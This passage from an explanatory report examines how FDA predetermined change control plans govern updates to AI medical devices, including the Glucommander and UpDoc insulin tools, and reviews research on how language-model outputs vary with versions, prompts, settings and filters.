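| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Imaging system used with a drug | Faster detection without an unacceptable loss of accuracy | A new patient population, or a different drug dose |

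A change isn't covered by the plan just because it performs well. The collapsed-lung function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the feeding-tube function, but it needs a new submission because the plan didn't include it. The ultrasound device already covers children, and the manufacturer only wants to tell users that it now works better for some of them.

In the FDA's alarm example, the manufacturer retrains the model to improve sensitivity and finds that it can also predict instability, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability. The example doesn't cover a manufacturer that notices such an ability and releases the update without disclosing the ability.

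### Describing the changes

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it and the specifications the device should meet afterward. "Retrain on images from additional hospitals to raise sensitivity from 88% to at least 90%, with no loss of specificity" is closer to what the FDA wants than "Improve the algorithm", which is far too vague, though a real entry would be much longer. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device.

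The plan must specify whether a person will review and release each update or software will apply it automatically. Automatic updates include continuous learning, in which the device adapts to new data during use. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that the manufacturer limit how far the device may change by itself. As of November 2024, it had not authorized any continuously learning device.

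The description must also specify whether all users will receive the same update. A manufacturer may instead adapt the device to a particular hospital or even patient, if it explains which local conditions justify the difference. Local adaptation could help a hospital whose patients differ from those in the original training data. But it also turns one authorized product into several versions, and good results at one hospital are weaker evidence about the version used at another. The FDA therefore wants the labeling to reflect changes made at individual sites.

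### The modification protocol

The second part, the modification protocol, is usually the longest. It sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, under the headings of data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. If the plan contains several changes, a table can show which methods apply to each.

Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect, label and store new cases. The cases are divided into training data to fit the model, tuning data to choose between versions, and test data to measure the result. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the other data. The protocol also defines the reference standard, which is the best available way to establish the right answer for each case. If the standard is a panel of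 radiologists, the FDA asks how many there will be, what they will see and how the manufacturer will settle disagreements between them.

For retraining, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change, from a few coefficients to the whole architecture. It also states what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift. It explains how it will limit overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training cases too closely and does worse on new ones.

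The performance evaluation section specifies the study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria (the results an update must achieve). The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version to guard against the gradual decline described earlier. The tests must also cover the parts of the device that were meant to stay the same, because retraining can improve one result while worsening another.

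The protocol should state that the manufacturer will record a failed test and not release the change. The one exception is that the manufacturer may rerun the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. This seems reasonable when, say, a batch of image files was corrupted, but the manufacturer makes that judgment about its own product.

Update procedures explain how the manufacturer will deliver the new version to users, check its cybersecurity, and track its performance and adverse events afterward. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria for going back to the previous version, whether users can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data through the new model and report any clinically meaningful differences.

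The protocol is supposed to produce the same evidence that the manufacturer would otherwise have sent to the FDA. The manufacturer instead keeps this evidence in its own files and assesses the results itself, using a method the FDA has approved.

A plan depends heavily on the manufacturer's quality system, which is its set of internal procedures for controlling design and production. The FDA must refuse premarket approval, including approval of any plan, if the production methods or controls don't meet its quality rules. For a 510(k), it can withhold clearance over such a failure only if the failure is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

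### The impact assessment

In the third part, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. For each change, it compares the device with only that change to the unchanged device. It then considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

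Changes that each pass their own test can still cause problems when combined. Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer of an X-ray program accept images from a cheaper, noisier machine and lower the threshold for flagging suspicious spots. Either change alone might add a tolerable number of false alarms, but together they could add far more because the program would flag much of the noise. The manufacturer also has to consider effects on other software functions and on any hardware the device controls.

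### A worked example: retraining an image classifier

A hypothetical program looks for one disease on chest X-rays. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new images if the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity stays above 87%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program finds. The confidence bound allows for the possibility that the test cases were easier than average by chance.

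The manufacturer has kept 500 positive cases away from its developers. The retrained version finds 462 of them, so the measured sensitivity is 462/500, or 92.4%. With a common approximation, the lower bound is

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.924 − 1.96 × √(0.924 × 0.076/500) ≈ 0.901

or about 90.1%. This is above 87%, so the update ships, provided that it meets the plan's other criteria.

Whether an update passes depends partly on the number of cases. If the manufacturer had only 100 positive cases and the program found 92, the measured sensitivity would be almost the same, but the lower bound would be 86.7% and the update would fail. With 500 positive cases, the program must find at least 449 to pass under this formula. The Wilson interval, a somewhat more careful formula, gives a lower bound of 86.8% for the same result, so the update would fail. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the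 formula before it sees the results.

A real plan would also set a similar bound on specificity, the share of healthy cases that the program does not flag. Otherwise, a program could find all 500 positive cases by flagging every X-ray, which would make it useless.

Repeated testing can also make the criterion unreliable. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% has roughly a 3% chance of finding 449 or more of 500 cases. If the manufacturer tried ten such versions and released whichever passed, the chance that at least one would pass could exceed 25%. Developers may also learn from the results what the test cases look like. The FDA therefore asks any manufacturer that will reuse its test data how it will prevent this.

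Suppose the retrained program can also recognize a second disease. As in the FDA's collapsed-lung example, the manufacturer can't report those findings to users under this plan, however accurate they are. The plan has no acceptance criterion for the second disease, and nobody has reviewed what would happen to patients if the program missed it.

A real update to Fibresolve, a program for diagnosing a form of lung scarring called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed a similar pattern. The FDA had authorized the change control plan with the original De Novo request. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not appreciably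 worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

### After the update

The manufacturer should state in the labeling from the start that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, so that users know its performance, inputs or use may change. After an update, the manufacturer describes what it changed, the evidence for the change and how the device now performs. It can do this through new instructions, release notes or a version history. It should not describe changes that are planned but not yet made, because a clinician might assume the device already has them. If the device has to carry a unique device identifier, the code by which hospitals and regulators track devices, a new version also needs a new identifier.

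Under section 515C, the FDA may also require a plan to include notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The guidance doesn't set a notice period before ordinary updates, and the option to decline one appears only as a question for the manufacturer to consider. A hospital that wants time to run its own tests before an update would have to check whether the plan allows for it or negotiate it.

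A change that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission. Releasing it without one generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that a company may not sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. This can apply even when the update improves the device. In the ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the manufacturer couldn't use the reference standard it had promised, so it had to go back to the FDA. A manufacturer can skip a listed change, or file a new submission for it, without departing from the plan.

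The plan itself is also hard to change. The FDA expects that revising it will generally require another submission, so a manufacturer can't simply correct a badly set criterion. The agency does intend to focus its review on what is new.

If another company uses the device as its predicate in a 510(k), it must compare its own product with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not a version updated under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This keeps one company's unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for another company's device. It also means that a newcomer may only have to match a version that its competitor has since improved.

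### How manufacturers use plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The share seems to be rising. Innolitics counted 12 plans among the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026, or about 14%. But this is only one quarter, and the two counts may use different definitions. The same quarter included 12 Special 510(k)s, a route for well-defined changes to a manufacturer's own device, so returning to the FDA for each change remains a practical alternative.

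Cardiovascular and radiology devices accounted for much of an earlier rise in 2024, according to Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of their planned changes involved retraining on new data, making the device compatible with more equipment or optimizing the algorithm, much like the FDA's examples. The preprint also counted 170 devices with plans across all specialties. Since Dabek and colleagues found only 43 AI devices with plans by the end of 2025, most of the 170 probably don't use AI.

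Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans. One plausible barrier is that a plan takes effort at the start, when a company wants to get its product to market and may not know which improvements it will want in two years.

The public can see only part of what the FDA authorizes. The agency recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and how users will be notified. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% of plans had a reported list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a notification method and 72% an impact assessment. Of the plans with a reported notification method, 70% used labeling or instructions, 33% messages in the product's interface, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release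 notes.

Those figures overstate disclosure, because a summary can mention a protocol without giving its acceptance criteria. On the radiology preprint's eight-point documentation scale, devices averaged 5 and some scored 0. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or gave the level of drift that would trigger retraining. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

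The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Glucommander is a good example of partial disclosure. Glucommander recommends insulin doses to hospital staff using fixed rules, without machine learning. Its manufacturer, Glytec, already had clearance and filed a new 510(k) to update the cybersecurity controls and add a plan, using its own earlier version as the predicate. The summary lists seven changes and the tests for each. All seven must undergo verification testing, which checks that the new function works as specified, and regression testing, which checks that the existing functions still work. Each change also needs at least one further test:

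| Planned change | Additional tests |
|---|---|
| Adjust doses for nutrition | Past patient data; blinded expert review |
| Adjust doses for insulin still active in the body | Past patient data; usability |
| Expand the target range for intravenous treatment | Blinded expert review |
| Let staff configure intravenous doses, with override controls | Usability |
| Monitor potassium and notify staff | Usability |
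| Modernize the user interface | Usability; accessibility |
| Add a mobile interface | Usability; cybersecurity |

The tests suit the changes. Anyone reading the summary can see that Glytec will run a new nutrition rule on past patient data and compare blood-glucose outcomes with a baseline. But the summary says only that the acceptance criteria "include pass rates for the defined tests", without giving the rates. A hospital therefore can't tell how much worse an outcome could get before Glytec would have to abandon the change.

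Seven changes across dosing, alerts and the interface also seem a lot for a plan meant to contain a few specific ones. Potassium monitoring looks more like a new feature than a refinement, though it fits the existing purpose, since insulin lowers potassium. The FDA's guidance for AI devices doesn't cover a rule-based product like this. The agency's proposal for other devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), makes similar recommendations but was still a draft in May 2026. Glucommander's plan suggests reviewers may accept a fairly wide range of changes when each is easy to define and test.

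### The assumptions behind the plan

Change control plans are based on the assumption that the manufacturer controls the change. In the guidance, the manufacturer decides when to retrain, tests the new version before patients encounter it, and can restore the old one. The FDA does allow for changes to other companies' products, such as a new operating system or cloud infrastructure, but it treats these as compatibility updates, which the manufacturer can test and then declare supported. For retraining, the FDA also asks which coefficients or layers will change and why. A company can answer only if it trains the model itself or knows a good deal about how someone else does.

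The manufacturer must also be able to describe the change and its likely effects beforehand. This is fairly easy for a program that gives one kind of answer. Retraining the X-ray classifier may make it better or worse at finding the disease, but the classifier won't start recommending drugs. However, in the FDA's alarm example, a model with a single task developed an unplanned ability.

Finally, the manufacturer needs a test set that covers the task. Five hundred positive X-rays and a similar number of healthy ones can cover the classifier's task if they come from suitable hospitals and patients, because every input is an X-ray and every answer is yes or no. Because its rules are fixed, Glytec can also switch off a new module and confirm that the old functions behave exactly as before. Retraining a neural network may change its answer to any image, so the manufacturer has to test the whole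 device again. It can detect a new error only if the test set includes cases that reveal it.

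## The plan authorized for UpDoc, an insulin-management tool with a language model

UpDoc is a prescription app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, together with a change control plan. In June 2026 its manufacturer, UpDoc (2026), announced that the app was the first cleared software as a medical device to use patient-facing large language models. It is therefore the closest example so far of a real test of change control plans for language-model tools. However, the public version of its plan lists changes to almost every part of the product except the language model.

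Two public documents describe the product: the FDA's decision summary and the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), which comes with the company's own 510(k) summary. Neither mentions a language model or any other AI.

### How the product divides the work

A clinician sets up a treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, either by typing them in or by telling the "UpDoc Agent" by voice or chat. A glucose meter or continuous monitor can also send readings directly. The software works out the next insulin instruction from the clinician's rules.

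The cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Given the same inputs, the algorithm should therefore always set the same dose, however the conversation went.

The rules limit a single dose adjustment to 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. Increases come 3 to 10 days apart, depending on the insulin. The dose can fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

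This design largely removes the risk that a language model will invent an insulin dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the main risk is now that the model will extract the wrong facts or send them to the wrong place. Suppose a patient who takes 20 units of a long-acting insulin and has a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL says "one fifteen", but the model records 150. The rules then treat an in-range reading as high and may raise the dose, though by default to no more than 24 units.

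One misheard number probably does little harm, especially if the software averages several readings. A consistent error is worse, because averaging doesn't remove it and the 20% limit applies to each step separately. Four increases at the limit would take the dose from 20 units to about 41. The clinician's maximum dose might stop this earlier, and so might low readings sent directly from a meter. Symptoms have no such backup, so if a patient mentions having felt shaky last night and the model records no symptoms, the lock won't operate.

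Errors could also occur when patients receive their new instructions through the agent. It isn't public whether the language model words these instructions or the app reads out fixed text. If the text is fixed, a tester could check every possible instruction in advance.

### The comparison with d-Nav

The company chose Hygieia's d-Nav System as its predicate. Caffrey (2019), in *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service*, reported that the FDA had cleared a d-Nav app that recommends insulin doses directly to patients. UpDoc and d-Nav both calculate the next dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, under a plan that a clinician sets up. Patients enter their data into d-Nav with a keypad.

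In its 510(k) summary, the company names voice and chat, symptom reporting and the lock as key differences from d-Nav. The comparison table in the FDA's decision summary lists only one difference, the types of insulin supported. The FDA mentions voice and text elsewhere in that summary, where it describes how patients enter data.

The FDA reviewed the product in under three months. The agency received the application on September 29, 2025, and classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry. The classification regulation for these calculators is named after predictors of lung function, and Innolitics notes that it lacks the detailed list of controls that often comes with a newer De Novo classification. If the company had needed a De Novo request, the FDA could have written controls for conversational data entry that later manufacturers would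 also have to meet, but this 510(k) gives them no such list to follow.

The evidence in the decision summary consists of usability studies and software documentation. The usability studies included clinicians, as well as patients whose experience with technology and managing diabetes varied. The FDA concluded that users could operate the device without errors that would compromise safety. The software documentation covered design specifications, testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity, at the level the FDA expects when a software failure could seriously harm a patient.

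The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under clinical studies, and the company states in its summary that it performed no clinical testing. The lack of testing is defensible for the dosing rules, which resemble those of an older product, d-Nav, and which an engineer can check case by case. It's less reassuring for the conversation, which d-Nav doesn't have. The usability studies may well have caught gross failures, but neither document gives the number of participants or how often the agent recorded an entry wrongly.

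### What the company may change

The FDA refers to "six categories of modifications" but numbers only five. The company also counts five, so the "six" is probably a slip.

| Category | Examples from the FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target glucose range; number of readings averaged; maximum dose; what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar | Clinical decision logic stays the same |
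| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dose ranges that follow updated guidelines | Supported insulins and their settings only |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; corrections before meals; sliding scales | Stays within the cleared dosing logic |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin; dashboards; icons | Safety-critical tasks keep the same steps |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit; a new glucose monitor; voice commands | Same types and quality of data |

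The dosing features look like the most ambitious category. Adding carbohydrate counting gives the software a new calculation, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to alter core clinical decision-making. The FDA may have accepted it because d-Nav already offers carbohydrate counting and a clinician would still set the rules.

Every change must pass every automated test of the individual pieces of code, how they work together and the existing functions. Clinical experts review each change, engineers check compatibility, and the company studies usability when the level of risk requires it. Insulin dosing must remain deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and no unit conversion may be wrong. The company will tell users about changes through the portal, the app and the labeling, and will add guided tours or training for larger changes.

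These public criteria are stricter and clearer than Glytec's for Glucommander, whose summary gives no pass rates. They suit fixed rules, for which each test has a known right answer and a failure means that something is broken, but they suit a language model much less well. A model that records 999 of every 1,000 entries correctly would make no mistakes in a test of 1,000 entries only about 37% of the time. Even after a test with no mistakes, a true error rate of up to about 0.3% would still be plausible. The manufacturer of a conversational tool would do better to set a maximum error rate, with a lower one for dangerous errors such as a missed symptom.

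It's also unclear whether the exact-match rule applies to speech. The FDA describes it as a rule for imported data, but "voice commands" are among the planned input methods. If the rule covers speech, the company would have to compare what patients said with what the software recorded, which is the most important test for this product.

None of the five categories covers replacing the language model or rewriting its prompt, even though a new model would leave the dosing rules unchanged. The company states that it will evaluate any change outside the plan to determine whether it needs a new submission. For a new model, it would therefore have to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as it would without a plan. It could reasonably decide either way, and if it decided against a submission, the public might never learn of the change.

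### What may be in the confidential file

According to the FDA's web page on AI devices, public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain. The UpDoc application may well name the model and its version, reproduce the prompt and report how accurately the agent records what patients say. The full plan presumably gives more detail under each category, and could conceivably allow a model update under one of them. But both summaries present the categories as the limits of the plan, and a new model doesn't fit naturally into any of them.

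Innolitics cites a January 2024 news report that the company behind UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud and Google's MedLM. Innolitics also describes a patent on using a language model to collect a patient's data while a clinical algorithm determines the dose. Neither the news report nor the patent establishes what was in the version that the FDA cleared almost two years after the report.

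On the day of the June announcement, Innolitics was unsure whether the company was referring to the December clearance or a possibly newer one. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's commentary both connect the announcement to the December clearance, which seems right. But the announcement also describes arranging laboratory tests and coordinating with care teams, while the cleared indications cover only insulin management in type 2 diabetes. Some of the extra functions may be administrative and need no clearance. A hospital that wants to use them should ask the company which ones the FDA reviewed.

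### Adding Spanish or Mandarin

The plan treats a new language as a change to the interface, like a change to icons or layout. This is sensible for buttons and fixed instructions, because the company can have a translator check every sentence and the underlying software stays the same.

A conversation in Spanish requires the language model to interpret speech or text that may not have been in the original tests. The Spanish word "mareado" can mean dizzy or nauseous, and the two may call for different responses under a treatment plan. In Mandarin, 14 is "shísì" and 40 is "sìshí", and confusing the two in an insulin dose would be serious. English has the same problem with "fourteen" and "forty", so the agent might do no worse in Mandarin, but somebody would have to measure that.

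The FDA's wording is language support "for patient instructions and app UI". This could exclude the conversation, in which case the company would have to assess a Spanish-speaking agent separately, or it could include the agent, since patients use it through the app. The company's condition that safety-critical tasks keep the same steps doesn't settle the question, because a patient reporting a symptom in Spanish could go through the same steps as in English and still have the symptom recorded wrongly.

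The narrow reading seems better unless the confidential protocol requires the company to test the agent with Spanish or Mandarin speakers and sets a limit on recording errors. There is also a good case for making the change easy, because a patient with limited English may already be making mistakes with the English version, and those mistakes would continue during a slow review.

### The earlier Stanford trial

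The company writes that its platform "follows" a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford Medicine. The randomized trial tested voice-based conversational AI for managing prescriptions of basal insulin, the long-acting kind that patients take to keep blood sugar steady between meals. According to Innolitics, the trial ran from March 24, 2021 to December 1, 2022, and the paper appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2023.

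The trial ended one day after the release of ChatGPT and months before that of GPT-4, so it can't have tested a product using GPT-4. The cleared device also supports mealtime and premixed insulins, which the trial didn't cover. The trial is evidence about whether patients can manage insulin by talking to software that follows a clinician's protocol, but not about how accurately a current language model records what they say. The FDA doesn't list the trial among the evidence for clearance.

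### Other cleared generative devices

UpDoc appears to be the only device authorized by early December 2026 whose manufacturer says it uses a language model to talk to patients. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) reviewed 1,016 earlier authorizations and found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, but none with a large language model. The following products come closest. Most of the details are from MedTech Dive, and the ultrasound clearance is from Reuter's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (2026).

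| Product | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| UpDoc, insulin management | Cleared; the manufacturer says it uses language models |
| DeepHealth, breast ultrasound analysis and reports | Cleared; not clearly generative, since software can also fill in a report template |
| Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary, draft X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation only |
| Modella AI, analysis of pathology images and clinical data | Breakthrough designation only |
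| Limbic, therapy by phone with an AI voice agent | In an FDA pilot that exempts it from authorization before sale |
| Dexcom, wellness advice from glucose data | On the market; Dexcom said it needed no submission |

The health department's September statement that the FDA had authorized no generative device still needs explaining. The MedTech Dive article that reported it also quotes UpDoc's chief executive but does not mention the clearance. An August MedTech Dive report made the weaker claim that "most" authorized AI devices do not incorporate generative AI. The FDA's narrow 2024 definition of a "GenAI-enabled device" is still the most likely explanation for the September statement, since fixed rules calculate UpDoc's doses. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency has since adopted a broader definition of generative AI itself,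 which includes models that generate text.

FDA officials may also have missed UpDoc. The agency compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and UpDoc's summaries contain none. A hospital that searches the same documents for cleared language-model tools could miss it too.

UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, the federal health research agency, chose the company in September 2026 to lead the development of an autonomous clinical AI system. The present design of UpDoc's insulin tool works because doctors already adjust insulin by rules that a programmer can write down. For many other clinical decisions, such as finding the cause of a patient's fatigue, nobody has a complete set of rules for the software to follow.

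## What changes in a language-model tool, and how far its behaviour shifts

The public version of UpDoc's plan leaves out the language model, so other manufacturers cannot use it as an example of how to cover a new model or a rewritten prompt. Whether a plan could cover such changes depends largely on how they affect a tool's answers, and researchers have measured some of these effects.

### Who makes each change, and who records it

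| Change | Who makes it | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Supplier releases it; manufacturer usually decides when to switch | Manufacturer's files, if they give the exact version |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Manufacturer, or supplier on its behalf | Manufacturer's files |
| Edited system prompt | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's files |
| New retrieved documents | Manufacturer, clinic or outside publisher | Document dates, if somebody saves the old copies |
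| New tools | Manufacturer and clinic | Manufacturer's files and the clinic's IT records |
| Sampling settings | Manufacturer, or supplier by changing what it allows | Manufacturer's files and the supplier's documentation |
| Safety filters | Manufacturer and supplier | Manufacturer's files, for its own filters only |
| User's wording | Clinician or patient | Conversation log, if the tool keeps one |

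The manufacturer of a device has to document its own design changes. The gaps are mostly in what other people change.

Medical researchers often don't record the model version either. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Of those that named a model family, 67.8% gave enough detail to identify the system, such as a version or an access date. Among randomized trials, the figure was 50%. The count seems to rely on titles and abstracts, so the full papers may include these details more often.

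### Repeated runs of an identical prompt

A tool's answers can vary even when nobody has changed anything. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* defines repeatability as agreement between outputs under identical conditions, and reproducibility as agreement between outputs under conditions that differ in a pre-specified way, such as a different user. A manufacturer needs to measure repeatability first, because otherwise it can't distinguish the effect of an update from ordinary variation.

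Clinical studies have found very different amounts of variation. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested several models on four difficult hospital decisions, presenting each description five times. Individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose decisions on which doctors also differ, so a changed recommendation wasn't necessarily wrong. Still, the advice a physician received would have depended partly on chance.

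*Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tested models on invented cases of chronic kidney disease at a temperature of zero. Grok gave the same answer to all three identical queries in 89% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 60%. In five cases, DeepSeek gave three different answers.

The figures are much lower if the outputs have to match character for character. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026), Rover, Siqueira and colleagues had eight models summarize abstracts of well-known AI papers or extract facts from them, in 4,104 runs. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed where the supplier allowed it. Models accessed through suppliers' interfaces reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for small models run on the researchers' own equipment.

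The 22.1% figure is an average of only two models, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek's chat model, also accessed through its supplier, gave the same output again 76% to 80% of the time. The researchers also ran the same small Llama model locally and through a hosting company, and concluded that the variation comes from the complexity of a supplier's infrastructure rather than from cloud hosting itself.

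Most of these differences looked harmless, and the outputs scored above 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. But such a score can miss important differences, since "increase the dose" and "decrease the dose" differ by two letters. By May 2026, Rover and colleagues had extended the study to 7,004 runs. They also took ten disagreements between runs about air pollution and respiratory health and had another model judge them blind. It classed five as real contradictions, three as equivalent and two as ambiguous. These cases were picked because they disagreed, so they can't show how common contradictions are, but the similarity score had missed the five real ones.

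The most recent measurements come from Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, for a total of 14 deployments. Each deployment received 70 prompts asking whether public FDA documents about blood glucose meters met a particular requirement. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days in October 2026.

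Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". GPT-6 Luna, through Microsoft's Azure service, was the least consistent on a single day, changing its verdict on 18 of the 70 prompts. The cited evidence varied more than the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 prompts and the passages it cited on 23. If a decision support tool behaved like this, two physicians who asked it the same question could check the same recommendation against different evidence.

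Suzuki's employer sells a repeatable alternative, and checking regulatory documents isn't clinical advice, but some of the results matter for any manufacturer that has to show what it tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same version and settings, changed its cited passages on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service and on one through Amazon's. A test record that gives only the model's name therefore doesn't fully identify the product. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but on one or two prompts, depending on the service, the verdict changed between days, which a single day of testing would have missed.

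Five matching runs are also weak evidence of stability. If each run had a 45% chance of departing from the usual answer, all five would still give that answer about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Clinicians vary too, sometimes more than a model does. *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* compared GPT-4o with people on extracting information from veterinary records, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Repeated runs of GPT-4o scored 0.98 at a temperature of zero and 0.93 at a temperature of 1, while the people scored 0.8 with one another. A tool whose output varies between runs could therefore still be more consistent than the staff who do the job now.

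### Prompt edits and the user's wording

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested clinical questions in five styles. One question asked where in the body blood would contain the least oxygen. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, correctly chose the coronary sinus under the formal, simplified and direct wordings. It chose a different vein under the original wording and when the prompt set up a role and told it to answer as it would in an exam. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often answers change. Larger models may be more consistent.

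A manufacturer's system prompt applies to every conversation, so editing it can change the tool's behaviour in all of them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no system prompt. The prompts came from eight families, such as instructions to put answering first, and each family was written at three levels of clarity and in three paraphrases. The paper found that the prompts changed a model's general readiness to respond in a certain way more than its ability to tell different kinds of request apart.

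If the same is true of a triage tool, a manufacturer that edits the prompt to catch more emergencies will mostly be moving a threshold, as with an X-ray program. The tool will miss fewer emergencies but send more healthy people to hospital. That may be a good trade, but a test that counted only missed emergencies would not detect the extra hospital visits.

A prompt edit can also have different effects on different models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) examined how smoking-cessation advice from six models varied with who was asking. The researchers added a prompt meant to guarantee everyone a minimum of factual content. The prompt narrowed the differences between users on most measures in most models. In Grok 4.3, it narrowed the gap between age groups by more than half, but users who weren't pregnant got fewer facts in total, apparently because the model compressed its answers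 too much. The researchers recommend checking each model separately, including on properties the prompt wasn't meant to affect.

Llama-3 did worse on the intern's plea after Weissman and colleagues added the FDA's examples to its prompt, which was similarly surprising. A manufacturer that has tested a prompt on one model version therefore shouldn't assume it will work the same way on the next.

The user's wording belongs in the tests rather than in a change control plan, because it isn't a change to the device. According to Innolitics, the FDA proposes a robustness benchmark in its discussion paper that would include repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations.

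### Documents, settings, filters and hardware

Giving a model the right documents can help, though not always by much. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* describes a cancer tool whose developers gave Claude 2, an old model, a standard set of US cancer guidelines. The tool was 89% accurate, compared with 86% for Claude 2 alone. Three percentage points seems fairly modest, though the review calls the gains substantial. Physicians can also check the tool's answers against the guidelines, which may be a stronger reason to include them.

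Updating the library can also affect questions unrelated to the new documents. Suzuki rebuilt a search index from the same text, using the default settings of a popular search engine, and got different results for 3 of 33 queries. The engine's keyword ranking also changed after a document was added and then deleted. A manufacturer that replaces an asthma guideline should therefore also check a few questions about diabetes.

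Small changes in temperature seem to affect a model's consistency less than the choice of model does. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, researchers asked models to predict which students would screen positive on a mental-health scale. On a subset of 400 students, a GPT model gave inconsistent answers for 15.5% at a temperature of 0 and 16.5% at 0.1, compared with 1.0% and 0.8% for a Gemini model.

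The manufacturer may not be able to choose the temperature. Of the seven commercial models in Suzuki's experiment, only Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a temperature of zero and used it. The two Gemini models accepted the setting but ignored it, and the other four rejected it.

Another setting limits how much a model reasons before it answers, and a manufacturer might well lower it to save time or money. Suzuki could lower it in eight deployments, and in seven of them the number of prompts with changing verdicts went up. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, it rose from 14 to 42 of the 70 prompts.

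Safety filters are harder to study from outside. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper covers how third-party models affect refusals, content policies and output formatting. A stricter self-harm filter, for example, could block an emergency physician's question about an overdose. There seem to be few published measurements of how a new filter, a new tool or fine-tuning changes clinical answers.

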